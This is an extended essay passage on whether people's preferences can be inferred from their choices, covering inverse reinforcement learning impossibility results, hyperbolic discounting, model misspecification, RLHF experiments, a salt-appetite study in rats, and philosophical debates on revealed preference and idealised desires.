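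In the comments on a blog post in which Armstrong presents the argument, he and a critic debate how strong the assumptions have to be. The critic says that everyday behavior rules out most of the silly accounts. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The reversed account implies that he wanted to stab himself, and the fixed-habit account implies that he didn't care. Armstrong replies that particular reward functions are easy to reject this way, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The critic answers that a test like his rejects large numbers of them at once, and that further tests would reject more.

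The critic has made a normative assumption that is hard to object to, which is that making the sandwich wasn't a mistake. The theorem doesn't show that every necessary assumption is more doubtful. But assumptions that seem just as harmless can fail. Another commenter considers assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely, a machine with that assumption would infer that people want that future.

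Armstrong's example in the post shows where such assumptions matter most. A simple agent presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to a second button, and pressing X again switches it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and X works like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and X frees it from a tedious obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys. The agent's complete program, only a few lines long, is consistent with all three interpretations. The same problem arises with people when a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement, watches them buy the product, and concludes that they wanted it.

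If behaviour isn't enough, an observer might look at how the agent produces it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may think from Bob's confident manner that he holds the one better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Either motive would explain the call. But one program for Alice calculates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half, while the other reads Bob's manner and calls when her chances look worse than half. An observer who could read the program would know which motive she had, provided its labels meant what they appeared to mean. A brain has no labels, so the observer would first have to find out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

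Armstrong draws a more radical conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that an agent's preferences are always an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, never a plain fact about the world. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described treating a thing as a rational agent to predict what it will do. Armstrong considers an interpreter who wants to know which preferences to satisfy, and argues that the best interpretation for prediction may be a poor guide to that. People naturally see others as wanting good things and sometimes failing to get them, because they evolved the machinery for empathy. An AI without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it wouldn't be wrong.

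A reader called Veedrac objected that this confuses preferences with the numbers that represent them. A temperature scale can use higher numbers for hotter things or for colder things, but some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argued, people like happiness better than agony in an objective sense, because liking is a real state they are in. Armstrong replied that an outside observer wouldn't see any specific set of preferences in people, and that it is enough for people to have preferences from their own point of view.

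Whether Armstrong or Veedrac is right depends on what a desire is. If wanting something involves feeling pleased at the thought of it, Veedrac has a good case. The sensible Ruth would enjoy the thought of her bed and the reversed Ruth the thought of exhaustion, so they would really differ even though they behave alike. The theory that wanting is a disposition to act also counts against the reversed account, because a woman who reliably does what she believes will get her to bed has no disposition to seek exhaustion. Armstrong could call that theory one more normative assumption. But if it captures what the word "want" means, anyone who asks what Ruth wants has to assume it. Neither theory is enough to determine exactly where Ruth's wishes end and her errors begin, and Armstrong's view remains plausible in harder cases than the umbrella.

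### A bias the observer understands

Researchers can also start from what psychologists know about human error, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in 2015. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the three inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Their program begins with many combinations of preference and bias, and gives more weight to those that make the observed choices likely. They also showed that a program that assumes only random error can infer a preference from a mistake the person keeps repeating.

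One of the biases they modelled was temptation. A person who discounts *exponentially*, with a constant discount factor, never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Experiments suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, the weights are 1 now, 1/2 one step later and 1/3 two steps later. The weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, which makes people unusually impatient about the immediate future.

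*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example about a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. To a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys the membership, so it beats going home. Once she has bought it, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

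People may handle this conflict differently. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that she wouldn't use it, so she never buys it. The same reward function and discounting can therefore lead to three kinds of behaviour, so an observer who knows that someone is a hyperbolic discounter still has to know which kind of planner that person is.

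Suppose the observer does know. Ruth and Tom are both naïve, both discount hyperbolically with k at 1, and have these rewards:

| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth wants to be fit, but Tom only wants a gym membership card. Before buying, each values their best plan at 1. Tom gets that value from the card alone and plans to go straight home. After buying, each values exercise at −1. If their choices follow the softmax rule with σ = 1, both buy a membership 73% of the time, and both then exercise 27% of the time. An observer could not tell Ruth from Tom by these choices, however many were recorded.

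Ruth and Tom would need opposite advice from a patient friend who discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9. Under Ruth's rewards, buying the card and exercising would be worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9, so the friend would send her to the gym. Under Tom's rewards it would be worth only 0.1, and he would do better to buy the card and stay at home. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in almost any environment that always ends after a limited number of steps, if the agent discounts the next step by a different factor from the friend. For every reward function, there is then another that produces the same behaviour from the agent but a different best policy for the friend.

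A new kind of choice could still help the observer tell Ruth and Tom apart. If the gym offered a membership that obliged people to attend, Ruth would see no difference between it and the ordinary kind, because she expects to exercise anyway, while Tom would prefer the ordinary one. As with the locked café door in the last section, the observer learns this from a change in what the agents can do, and only by relying on a correct model of their naïvety.

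### A model that is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, and even a small inaccuracy can greatly distort an observer's estimate of what someone wants. Suppose a driver cares enough about red lights that she would deliberately run only one in a million, but she fails to notice one in a thousand. An observer who allows for softmax errors but not for inattention sees her run about one light in a thousand. With σ at 1, the observer takes the logarithm of the odds and infers a difference in value of about 6.9 between stopping and driving on. The true difference is about 13.8, so failing to model a lapse that occurs at one junction in a thousand halves the estimate of how much she minds running a red light.

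The logarithm turns tiny differences between the probabilities of rare events into large differences in inferred value. This error would barely affect predictions of her driving. But if a car learned its reward function this way, that function would give red lights half the weight she does. If its designers then removed the errors of attention, the car would run red lights on purpose more often than she would.

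In their longer work, Skalse and Abate study misspecification in general, meaning the mismatch between the model an observer assumes and how the agent really behaves. They write that the problem might be manageable if a mostly accurate model always led to a mostly accurate reward function, but may be insurmountable in practice if slight errors can produce large ones. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that an observer's mistakes about which options the person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

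Since nobody can write down a perfect model of human error, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn one from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this approach as a promising first try. The program starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit people who make systematic ones. This avoids the impossibility result by assuming either that the true planner is close to the starting point, or that the program can be trained on tasks where what the person wants is already known. The second assumption is reasonable for an experimenter who pays people to collect coins in a game. It is harder to justify for the rest of their lives, because people may plan differently when they collect coins than when they make decisions about marriage. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach has significant practical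 difficulties.

### False beliefs

Some mistakes come from false beliefs rather than errors of planning. When Ruth leaves early because she is wrong about the last bus, she is reasoning correctly from a false belief. She might also be wrong about how much something will hurt, which a later section covers.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a way to separate a person's goals from their beliefs when they compare short clips of behaviour. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure quickly, and each step reduces its reward by 1. One clip shows a single step that leaves the robot at the left edge. The other shows two steps towards the treasure. Two people with the same goal for the robot may choose different clips because they have different beliefs about the grid. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the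 second clip, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around may prefer the first, because the robot could step off the left edge and appear on the right beside the treasure.

The model in the last section, which compares only the total reward within each clip, leaves out beliefs and predicts that everyone will tend to prefer the shorter clip. Another model scores each clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. This model accounts for the future, but a machine using it must assume that the person's beliefs are correct. If the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, the machine infers a large reward for moving left at the edge.

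Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the total reward within the clip plus V, the person's own estimate of the value of the state where it ends. V may be completely wrong. The machine estimates both the reward function and V from the choices, and any mistaken hope about the left edge should show up in V. When two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels out, so a preference between them can only come from the rewards within the clips. If Ruth compares two evenings that both end with her in bed at one o'clock, one spent dancing and the other at a bus stop, her false belief about the last bus doesn't affect her answer.

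They prove that the reward function recovered this way ranks possible futures as the person does if three conditions hold. Her preferences over endless futures must fit some reward function. She must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. The starting point must also eventually stop affecting the imagined future, so that no clip changes the long-run average.

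They then tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. Although the two people made different choices, the program recovered their shared reward function in both cases from about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Large values of V slowed learning, and pairs of clips that ended in the same state sped it up. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the method works when the model is true but not whether real people fit it.

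The method also needs Ruth to see what happened in each clip and judge it, whereas ordinary IRL needs only a record of her actions. It still rests on the normative assumption that people tend to choose the clip with the higher score. If we reverse the signs of the reward and V and suppose that people tend to choose the lower score, the predictions are identical. Marklund and Van Roy have found a way to separate goals from beliefs for someone who is basically trying to get what she wants.

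### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can tell people how to turn their wishes into answers instead of finding out how they already do it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a machine learns a reward function from people's comparisons. Participants compared pairs of routes in a delivery game where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and the destination added 50. They learned these scoring rules first, so the experimenters knew the true reward function and could check what a program inferred from the answers.

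In one experiment, the screen showed some participants the total reward of each route and others its regret. Around 40 people took part in each condition, and both groups' choices moved clearly towards the number they saw. This method only works if the experimenter already knows the reward function, so a more practical experiment taught people to work out one of the two numbers themselves. With ten people in each condition, the training also changed choices in the intended direction. Programs learned better reward functions from people trained to use regret, but worse ones from people trained to add up rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to identification problems in the model that adds up rewards, since people can answer exactly as a model assumes and still leave the reward function undetermined.

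The training transferred only partly to a new game about a spaceship. People who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so. Those who had learned about regret made choices that fitted the regret model no better than untrained people's did, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the summed-reward model. This is some evidence that people naturally look beyond the clip they are shown when they compare behaviour.

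Changing the question was easier but had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards adding up rewards. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to draw attention to where each route ended up moved people significantly towards the regret model instead. Each of these conditions had only nine or ten people, so the differences between questions may not be reliable.

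Training of this kind teaches people part of the planner, so the observer's assumptions about the planner are more likely to be true. It is most useful where people already know what they want but might express it in several ways. In the delivery game, the experimenters had told participants what every coin and move was worth, but nobody has told Ruth how many points to give sleep, friends and umbrellas. If she is unsure what they are worth to her, an instruction to report the total may affect her answer as well as how she expresses it.

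## Do choices show what an agent would want in other circumstances?

Ruth makes each choice in one particular situation, but a reward function gives a number to every action in every situation, including those she has never been in. At all the parties on record, she was sober, had eaten dinner, and had heard nothing from her sister, who is recovering from an operation. An observer has to fill in the function's values for other situations using something other than these recorded choices.

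An agent's past choices may not show a desire for two reasons. The agent may already have the desire but never have been in a situation where it would affect a choice. For example, Ruth would stop dancing to take a call from her sister, but her sister has never called during a party. Or the agent may not have the desire yet. Four glasses of wine would give Ruth a desire to keep dancing that she doesn't have now.

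We can describe the second desire as a fact about someone's present state, but that doesn't mean she has the desire now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) points out that when a claim about what someone would want rests on an actual feature of her, we can restate it as the claim that she is such that she would want it. Sober Ruth is already such that wine would make her want to dance. This fact about her constitution doesn't mean that she wants to dance now, just as a block of ice that would flow if warmed is still solid.

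### Does hunger change the reward function?

We can represent desires that depend on the agent's condition by writing the reward function as r(s,m,a), where m is an internal state such as hunger, thirst or drunkenness. On this *single-function* reading of a hypothetical desire, Ruth has one reward function all her life, and the part of it where m is "hungry" describes what she would want if she were hungry. If she has never been hungry, that part has never affected her behaviour.

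On the *replacement* reading, Ruth has one reward function while she is fed, and hunger replaces it with another. So what she would want if she were hungry depends on a function she doesn't have yet.

Her behaviour while fed can't show which reading is right, provided that nothing she does in that time has consequences for a hungry Ruth. On the single-function reading, the value of an action is then

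Q(s,fed,a) = r(s,fed,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state, in which she is still fed)

This equation doesn't include Ruth's rewards when she is hungry, so they could be anything. If the reward function that the replacement reading assigns her while fed equals r(s,fed,a), both readings produce the same values and choices. Even an unlimited record of those choices wouldn't show which reading is correct or what her rewards would be when hungry.

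Letting Ruth get hungry and watching what she does doesn't show whether her reward function has changed. Suppose she refuses a cold pie when she is fed and eats it when she is hungry. A single reward function that assigns the pie a different value in each state predicts this, and so does a pair of reward functions, one for each state, that each assign it a fixed value. The observer does learn what hungry Ruth wants, which may be all that matters for feeding her.

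The readings predict different choices when Ruth's choice in one state has consequences in the other. In this example, eating a pie is worth −1 to her when fed and 4 when hungry, and not eating is worth 0. She has just had dinner and knows she will be hungry on the way home. She can put a pie in her bag, which is a nuisance worth −1. With γ at 0.9 and the walk home one step later, the single-function Ruth values taking the pie at −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The Ruth whose function will be replaced expects to eat the pie on the walk home, but she judges eating it then by the function she has now, so she values taking it at −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. If σ is 1, the single-function Ruth takes the pie 93% of the time and the other takes it 13% of the time.

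One packed pie wouldn't show what Ruth would want at the party, because she might just like a full bag. The observer should check whether she still packs one when she knows the party will include supper. She also has to foresee her hunger, which people are often bad at.

People do pack food after dinner, so the single-function reading suits hunger quite well. Drink looks more like replacement. When sober Ruth asks a friend to put her in a taxi if she gets drunk, she is acting against a desire she expects to have. But she may be counting the pleasure of the dancing and still giving more weight to tomorrow's exam. If so, she should be less eager to arrange the taxi before a party that she would find especially wonderful when drunk. If she judges the whole evening by her sober reward function, her drunken pleasure should make no difference. (She could also be a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter,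 like the one in the last section who never buys a gym membership.)

An agent on the replacement reading could also judge each future moment by the reward function it will have at that moment. It would then make the same choices as a single-function agent in every situation, and the readings would differ only in notation. They are separate hypotheses only if the agent judges its future by its present desires, even when its later desires will be different.

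### Rats that learned to avoid salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested how well past avoidance predicts what an animal will want in a new bodily state. They used salt because laboratory rats normally never run short of sodium, though wild animals often do. A rat short of sodium likes salty tastes that would otherwise disgust it.

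Researchers trained twelve rats in a chamber with several metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and another was followed by nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats had learned what followed each lever. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

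One night, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so that the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

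The rats got the salt solution again only after this test. They responded with the tongue movements that rats make to pleasant tastes, at 40 times the level of any previous day. A few days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, Robinson and Berridge showed them the lever without liquid once more, and the rats were much less attracted to it.

An observer who fitted a reward function to the rats' choices on the training days would have concluded that the salt lever had a negative value. That was correct for those days but wrong for the next one, when the value was positive. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Watching an agent in a second environment can resolve some ambiguities about its reward, but these rats would have avoided the lever in a hundred different cages if they had plenty of sodium in their blood. The observer needed either a record of rats short of sodium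 or some knowledge of how their bodies work.

False beliefs don't explain the result either. The rats had learned that the lever comes before an intensely salty taste, and they had no reason to doubt this when they woke up wanting salt. Their attraction to that taste had changed instead.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the attraction of a cue is

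r + log κ + γ × (value of what follows)

where r is the value the animal learned in the past and κ represents its present bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, and since log 1 = 0 the learned value stands. Suppose that r is −2 and nothing of value follows. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, and the attraction of the cue goes from −2 to about 1. The animal doesn't need to learn anything for this to happen. During training κ never moved from 1, so the rats' behaviour contained no information about what a different κ would do.

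This is a version of the single-function reading, with κ in place of m. Some computational models of animal learning take the same approach. The model in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive that tracks how far the body is from its balanced state. But the experiment can't show whether the single-function or the replacement reading is correct, because the rats had no opportunity during training to prepare for a salt shortage.

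The study used only twelve rats, but essentially all of them showed the effect, and it agrees with older work. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which rats tasted something sour or bitter mixed with salt. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter taste on its own, although they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* suggests that salt may be the only food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Milder changes are common. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives examples such as food, which is more rewarding to the hungry, and warmth, which is more rewarding to the cold. An observer who ignored these states would usually misjudge how strongly an agent wants something, but not whether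 the agent wants it or wants to avoid it.

What a rat does also depends on how the experimenter tests for the desire. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats had learned that some action would get them salt. When those rats ran short of sodium, they didn't perform the action more until they had tasted salt while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think those rats were relying on their memory of how good the result of the action had been, while a lever that has come to stand for saltiness can attract a rat directly. (In another study, rats short of sodium did press more on a lever they associated with salt, perhaps because the lever was a cue for salt as well as a means of getting it.) So there may be no single answer to what a rat would choose if it were short of salt, because it might run to a cue for salt and still fail to do what would get it salt. To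 infer a desire from either result, the observer needs a theory of how rats turn desires into behaviour, which is the problem of the unknown planner again.

### Patterns of choice or states of mind

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the rats' biology should count as evidence of preference. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) describe *behaviourists* as treating a preference as a convenient way to redescribe how someone is disposed to behave. *Mentalists* think a preference is something real that explains the behaviour, as electrons explain what happens in a wire. According to Dietrich and List, behaviourism went out of fashion long ago in psychology and linguistics but is still the orthodox view in economics.

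The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a well-known defence of the orthodox view. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes their claim that economists can learn from their data, at most, what someone wanted, or chose, on one specific occasion. They argue that a doctor can't find out how much a patient dislikes risk by examining her body, because only her choices reveal it. They also argue that a new theory from psychology or brain science matters to economics only if it makes new predictions about choices, which economists can test, and that the evidence that inspired the theory stops mattering once economists know what it predicts.

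In a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that brain science and economics can't refute each other. If drug addicts made perfectly consistent purchases, nobody would conclude that addicts have no limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Gul and Pesendorfer think it would be just as absurd to use facts about the brain to refute an economic theory. According to Econlib, this argument is fairly persuasive for brain scans but not for psychology, because economic models with false psychological assumptions have a poor foundation.

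Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, names Amartya Sen and Daniel Hausman among the many critics of the choice-pattern view. Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing an option they expect will leave them worse off, so a single ranking can't both describe their choices and measure their welfare. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) defends his claim that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable". He thinks economists already use preferences as everyone else does, to explain and predict what people do. In his account, a preference is a person's own comparison of two things, taking into account everything that matters to her.

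One difficulty is that Ruth's departure reveals a preference only if we know what she thought she was choosing between, and her thoughts are mental states. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts this but argues that it is not a serious problem for the theory. On her view, revealed preference theorists have to be mentalists about options, meaning that they must describe the options as the agent sees them. They can say Ruth turned down "stay and walk home" because that is what she thought staying involved, and still hold that her preference is just a pattern in how she chooses among options described that way.

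A limited number of purchases or parties can't include choices that nobody has had to make. A defender of the choice-pattern view can reply that the pattern includes what people would choose. Hausman objects to relying on hypothetical choices. When Ruth has eaten, we can't observe what she would choose if she were hungry, so we have to work it out, normally by considering what she would believe and want. Her preferences then explain the hypothetical choices, so those choices can't define her preferences. An economist who relies on hypothetical choices also gives up the advantage of studying only what can be observed.

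The objection is convincing for most predictions about people, but we can sometimes predict a hypothetical choice without first attributing a preference. A physiologist who knew what a lack of sodium does to the brain, and had seen other rats in that state, could have predicted that these rats would approach the lever. An engineer reasons in the same way about whether an unbroken glass is fragile. So a behaviourist may include hypothetical choices in the pattern if she can find out about them independently. But this makes Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence much less attractive. They are right that the physiologist's theory makes a new prediction about behaviour, which behaviour can test. Before the test, though, the biology was the only reason to expect the rats to change. Anyone who has to predict people's behaviour under conditions she can't try out first is always in the same position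 as the physiologist before the test.

*How mindless is standard economics really?* (Schipper, 2009) argues that economists depend on evidence other than choices, because standard economic theory has content that no procedure for eliciting choices could reveal.

Whichever side is right, a claim about someone's values has to predict what she would do in new circumstances as well as summarise what she has done. If Ruth values sleep above company, we should be able to predict what she does when she learns that her exam is off, or when she expects everyone else to go home early. These predictions depend on a larger model of Ruth that also includes her beliefs, body and habits, and they can't be much better than that model.

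### Behavioural and felt wanting

The dispute is partly about the word "want". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses. In the *behavioural* sense, someone wants a thing if she is disposed to try to get it, and anything she does voluntarily is something she wanted to do. In the *felt* sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, she finds the thing appealing and tends to think of it with pleasure. People can voluntarily do things that they don't want to do at all in this second sense. Heathwood borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which one friend tells another, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do". This would be a contradiction if "want" had only one meaning.

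Suppose that you and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it, and you crave it all evening but never regret what you did. You most wanted your friend to have the slice in the behavioural sense, but in the felt sense you wanted it yourself. Heathwood argues that only felt desires count towards how well a life goes. The example also matters for prediction. An observer who concluded from your refusal that you don't care for pizza would be surprised to see you eat the next slice you found when you were alone. Thoma could correct the prediction by describing what you refused as "a slice my friend wants", but the observer would have to know that you saw it that way.

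Heathwood says that hypothetical choices determine the strength of a behavioural desire. You most want the option you would pick, and next most want the one you would pick if the first weren't available. This ranks the options but doesn't measure how much more you want one than another. Oddly, it also counts some desires as extremely strong even though the person feels little about them. In an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, Lois is at a museum when she hears other visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and wants not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to satisfy this desire than almost any other she has that day, yet she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and feels neither fear nor relief.

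Someone may also be disposed to do something without any felt desire to do it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't enjoy it or hope to hear anything. Philosophers who think desiring is just being motivated would say he wants to turn on radios. Lauria and Deonna (2017) explain in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* that other philosophers think desiring something involves seeing some good in it, and so conclude that he doesn't want to. Both groups would predict that he'd turn on any silent radio he came across.

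Asking what an agent would want in other circumstances therefore means asking both what it would choose and what it would feel. An observer can answer the first question by putting the agent in those circumstances and offering it choices. The second also needs other evidence, which Robinson and Berridge looked for by filming the rats' faces. In their new state, more than 80% of the rats made tongue and paw movements associated with pleasure in response to the lever alone, before any salt arrived. This suggests that the lever had come to please the rats as well as attract them, although the movements don't prove that the rats felt pleasure.

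### When the test changes the desire

What someone would do if an opportunity arose may not show what she wants now, because the opportunity might change what she wants. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, observed that people who define something by what would happen under some condition often overlook that the condition might change the thing they are defining.

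Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely if she goes too long without a conversation but is exhausted for weeks after having one. She hasn't spoken to anyone for a very long time, and an old school friend is in town, so she has every reason to ring her. Now suppose somebody reasons with her about what to do. By the end, that conversation has exhausted her, and she doesn't want to ring her friend at all.

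Hyun uses the case against a theory of reasons for action proposed by the philosopher Kate Manne, but it is equally a problem for an observer who defines what Ms. Introvert wants now as what she would choose after being questioned. The observer is trying to find r(s,m,a) for ringing the friend when m is "lonely". Suppose ringing is worth 5 to her in that state and −3 when m is "exhausted", and doing nothing is always worth 0. With σ at 1, she would ring more than 99% of the time if left alone, and about 5% of the time after the interview. Because the interview changes her state from "lonely" to "exhausted", it accurately measures the reward for ringing when she is exhausted, not the one the observer was trying to find.

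Manne has a reply to some cases of this kind. A man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass contains petrol. He has a reason to find out what is in it, but he would have no interest in finding out if an adviser had already told him everything. Manne suggests a shorter conversation, in which the adviser says only that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks and asks whether he would like to know more. He would say yes. Hyun agrees that this deals with the petrol case, but we can stipulate that even the shortest exchange exhausts Ms. Introvert. For her, it would be better to leave a telephone beside her and watch from a distance.

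A question can also create a desire. Before Lois overheard the other visitors, she had no view about dinosaurs. If someone had asked whether she wanted one to eat her, she would have sincerely said no, but she might have formed that desire while answering. If someone asked Ruth in the middle of a dance whether she wants her sister to recover, she would say yes just as quickly, but she has wanted it all evening. The answers alone don't distinguish a desire that someone already had from one that the question produced. Evidence from before the question might, such as Ruth leaving her phone on when she usually turns it off at parties.

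Philosophers have found the same difficulty with physical things. According to a simple theory set out in *Teleological Dispositions*, a vase is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The theory fails for dispositions that the striking itself can give or take away, which philosophers call *finkish*. For example, a vase that toughened at the first touch of a hammer would survive the blow, although it had been fragile until then. David Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions come and go and that we can cause them to, as glass-blowers do when they heat a new joint to make it less fragile.

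Hypothetical desires can still be real, and we can still study them. Robinson and Berridge wanted to know what rats would want if they were short of sodium, so it made sense to make the rats short of sodium. But it would be wrong to conclude that the rats had secretly wanted salt on the days when they were pressed against the far wall.

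## Can the desires of a better-informed self be inferred from choices?

People who ask what Ruth would want in other circumstances are often trying to help her. For that purpose, what she would want if she knew the real time of the last bus is a better guide than what she would want after four glasses of wine, because her mistake about the bus makes her act against her own wishes. Many philosophers therefore think that what is good for a person depends on her idealised desires rather than her actual ones.

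The usual examples involve ignorance. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass, but would stop wanting to if he learned that it held poison. Another man wants to see somebody hanged, but would lose the desire if he learned that this person was the defence lawyer and not the accused. The paper calls it obvious that such changes are for the better. Ignorance can also prevent a desire from forming. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. If he never tried it, a record of every meal he ate would show no sign of this.

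### Three ways to improve a person

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what she would now desire on the whole if she accurately foresaw the consequences of everything she could do and fully imagined what each would be like. Under this definition, the hypothetical Ruth has better foresight and imagination than the actual Ruth, but the same character.

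In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person vividly and repeatedly considers the relevant facts to see whether a desire survives. The therapist supplies facts but doesn't tell the person what to value. Suppose Ruth dreads being out after eleven because of her father's shouting years ago. If the dread faded after she often reminded herself that nobody is waiting up for her now, Brandt would count it as irrational.

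In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed self would want the actual self to want, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two selves can have different needs. A fully informed Ruth would not want to look at a bus timetable, because she would already know it by heart, but the actual Ruth needs one. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model. The model avoids the conditional fallacy in cases like the timetable, because the adviser can want things for Ruth that the adviser has no use for.

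For Sidgwick's definition, the observer now also has to predict what Ruth would want with better foresight. For Railton's, she has to predict both that and how the informed Ruth would feel about the ignorant one.

### Can one person compare all her possible lives?

Each of these refinements answers a real problem. But *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* argues that together they lead to a theory that is either implausible or has lost its main attraction. The theory was attractive because it made Ruth's good depend on what Ruth herself wants, and the improved Ruth may be hard to recognise as Ruth.

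*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view, from which a person could see every life she might lead and know what each would be like to live. Rosati doubts that anyone could have such a view. How a life seems to the person living it depends on her character, and different lives would give Ruth different characters. Crowded parties might delight her after ten years as an actress and appal her after ten years as a lighthouse keeper. Even if she remembered both decades, she would have to judge them with a particular temperament, which might favour one of them.

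Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. One of his examples is an Amish life, lived without knowing what the rest of society has to offer. Not knowing is part of what that life is like, so an adviser who remembers the alternatives can't experience it as the Amish person does. Sobel considers letting the adviser live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have had each experience, but might still be unable to compare them fairly.

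The best reply is to require less than full information. The thirsty man needs only one fact about one glass, and Ruth can get good advice about the bus from someone who has never imagined life in a lighthouse. For most decisions, it may be enough for an adviser to know how the available options compare. But "informed enough" is a less definite standard than "fully informed" seemed to be, because somebody has to decide which facts matter.

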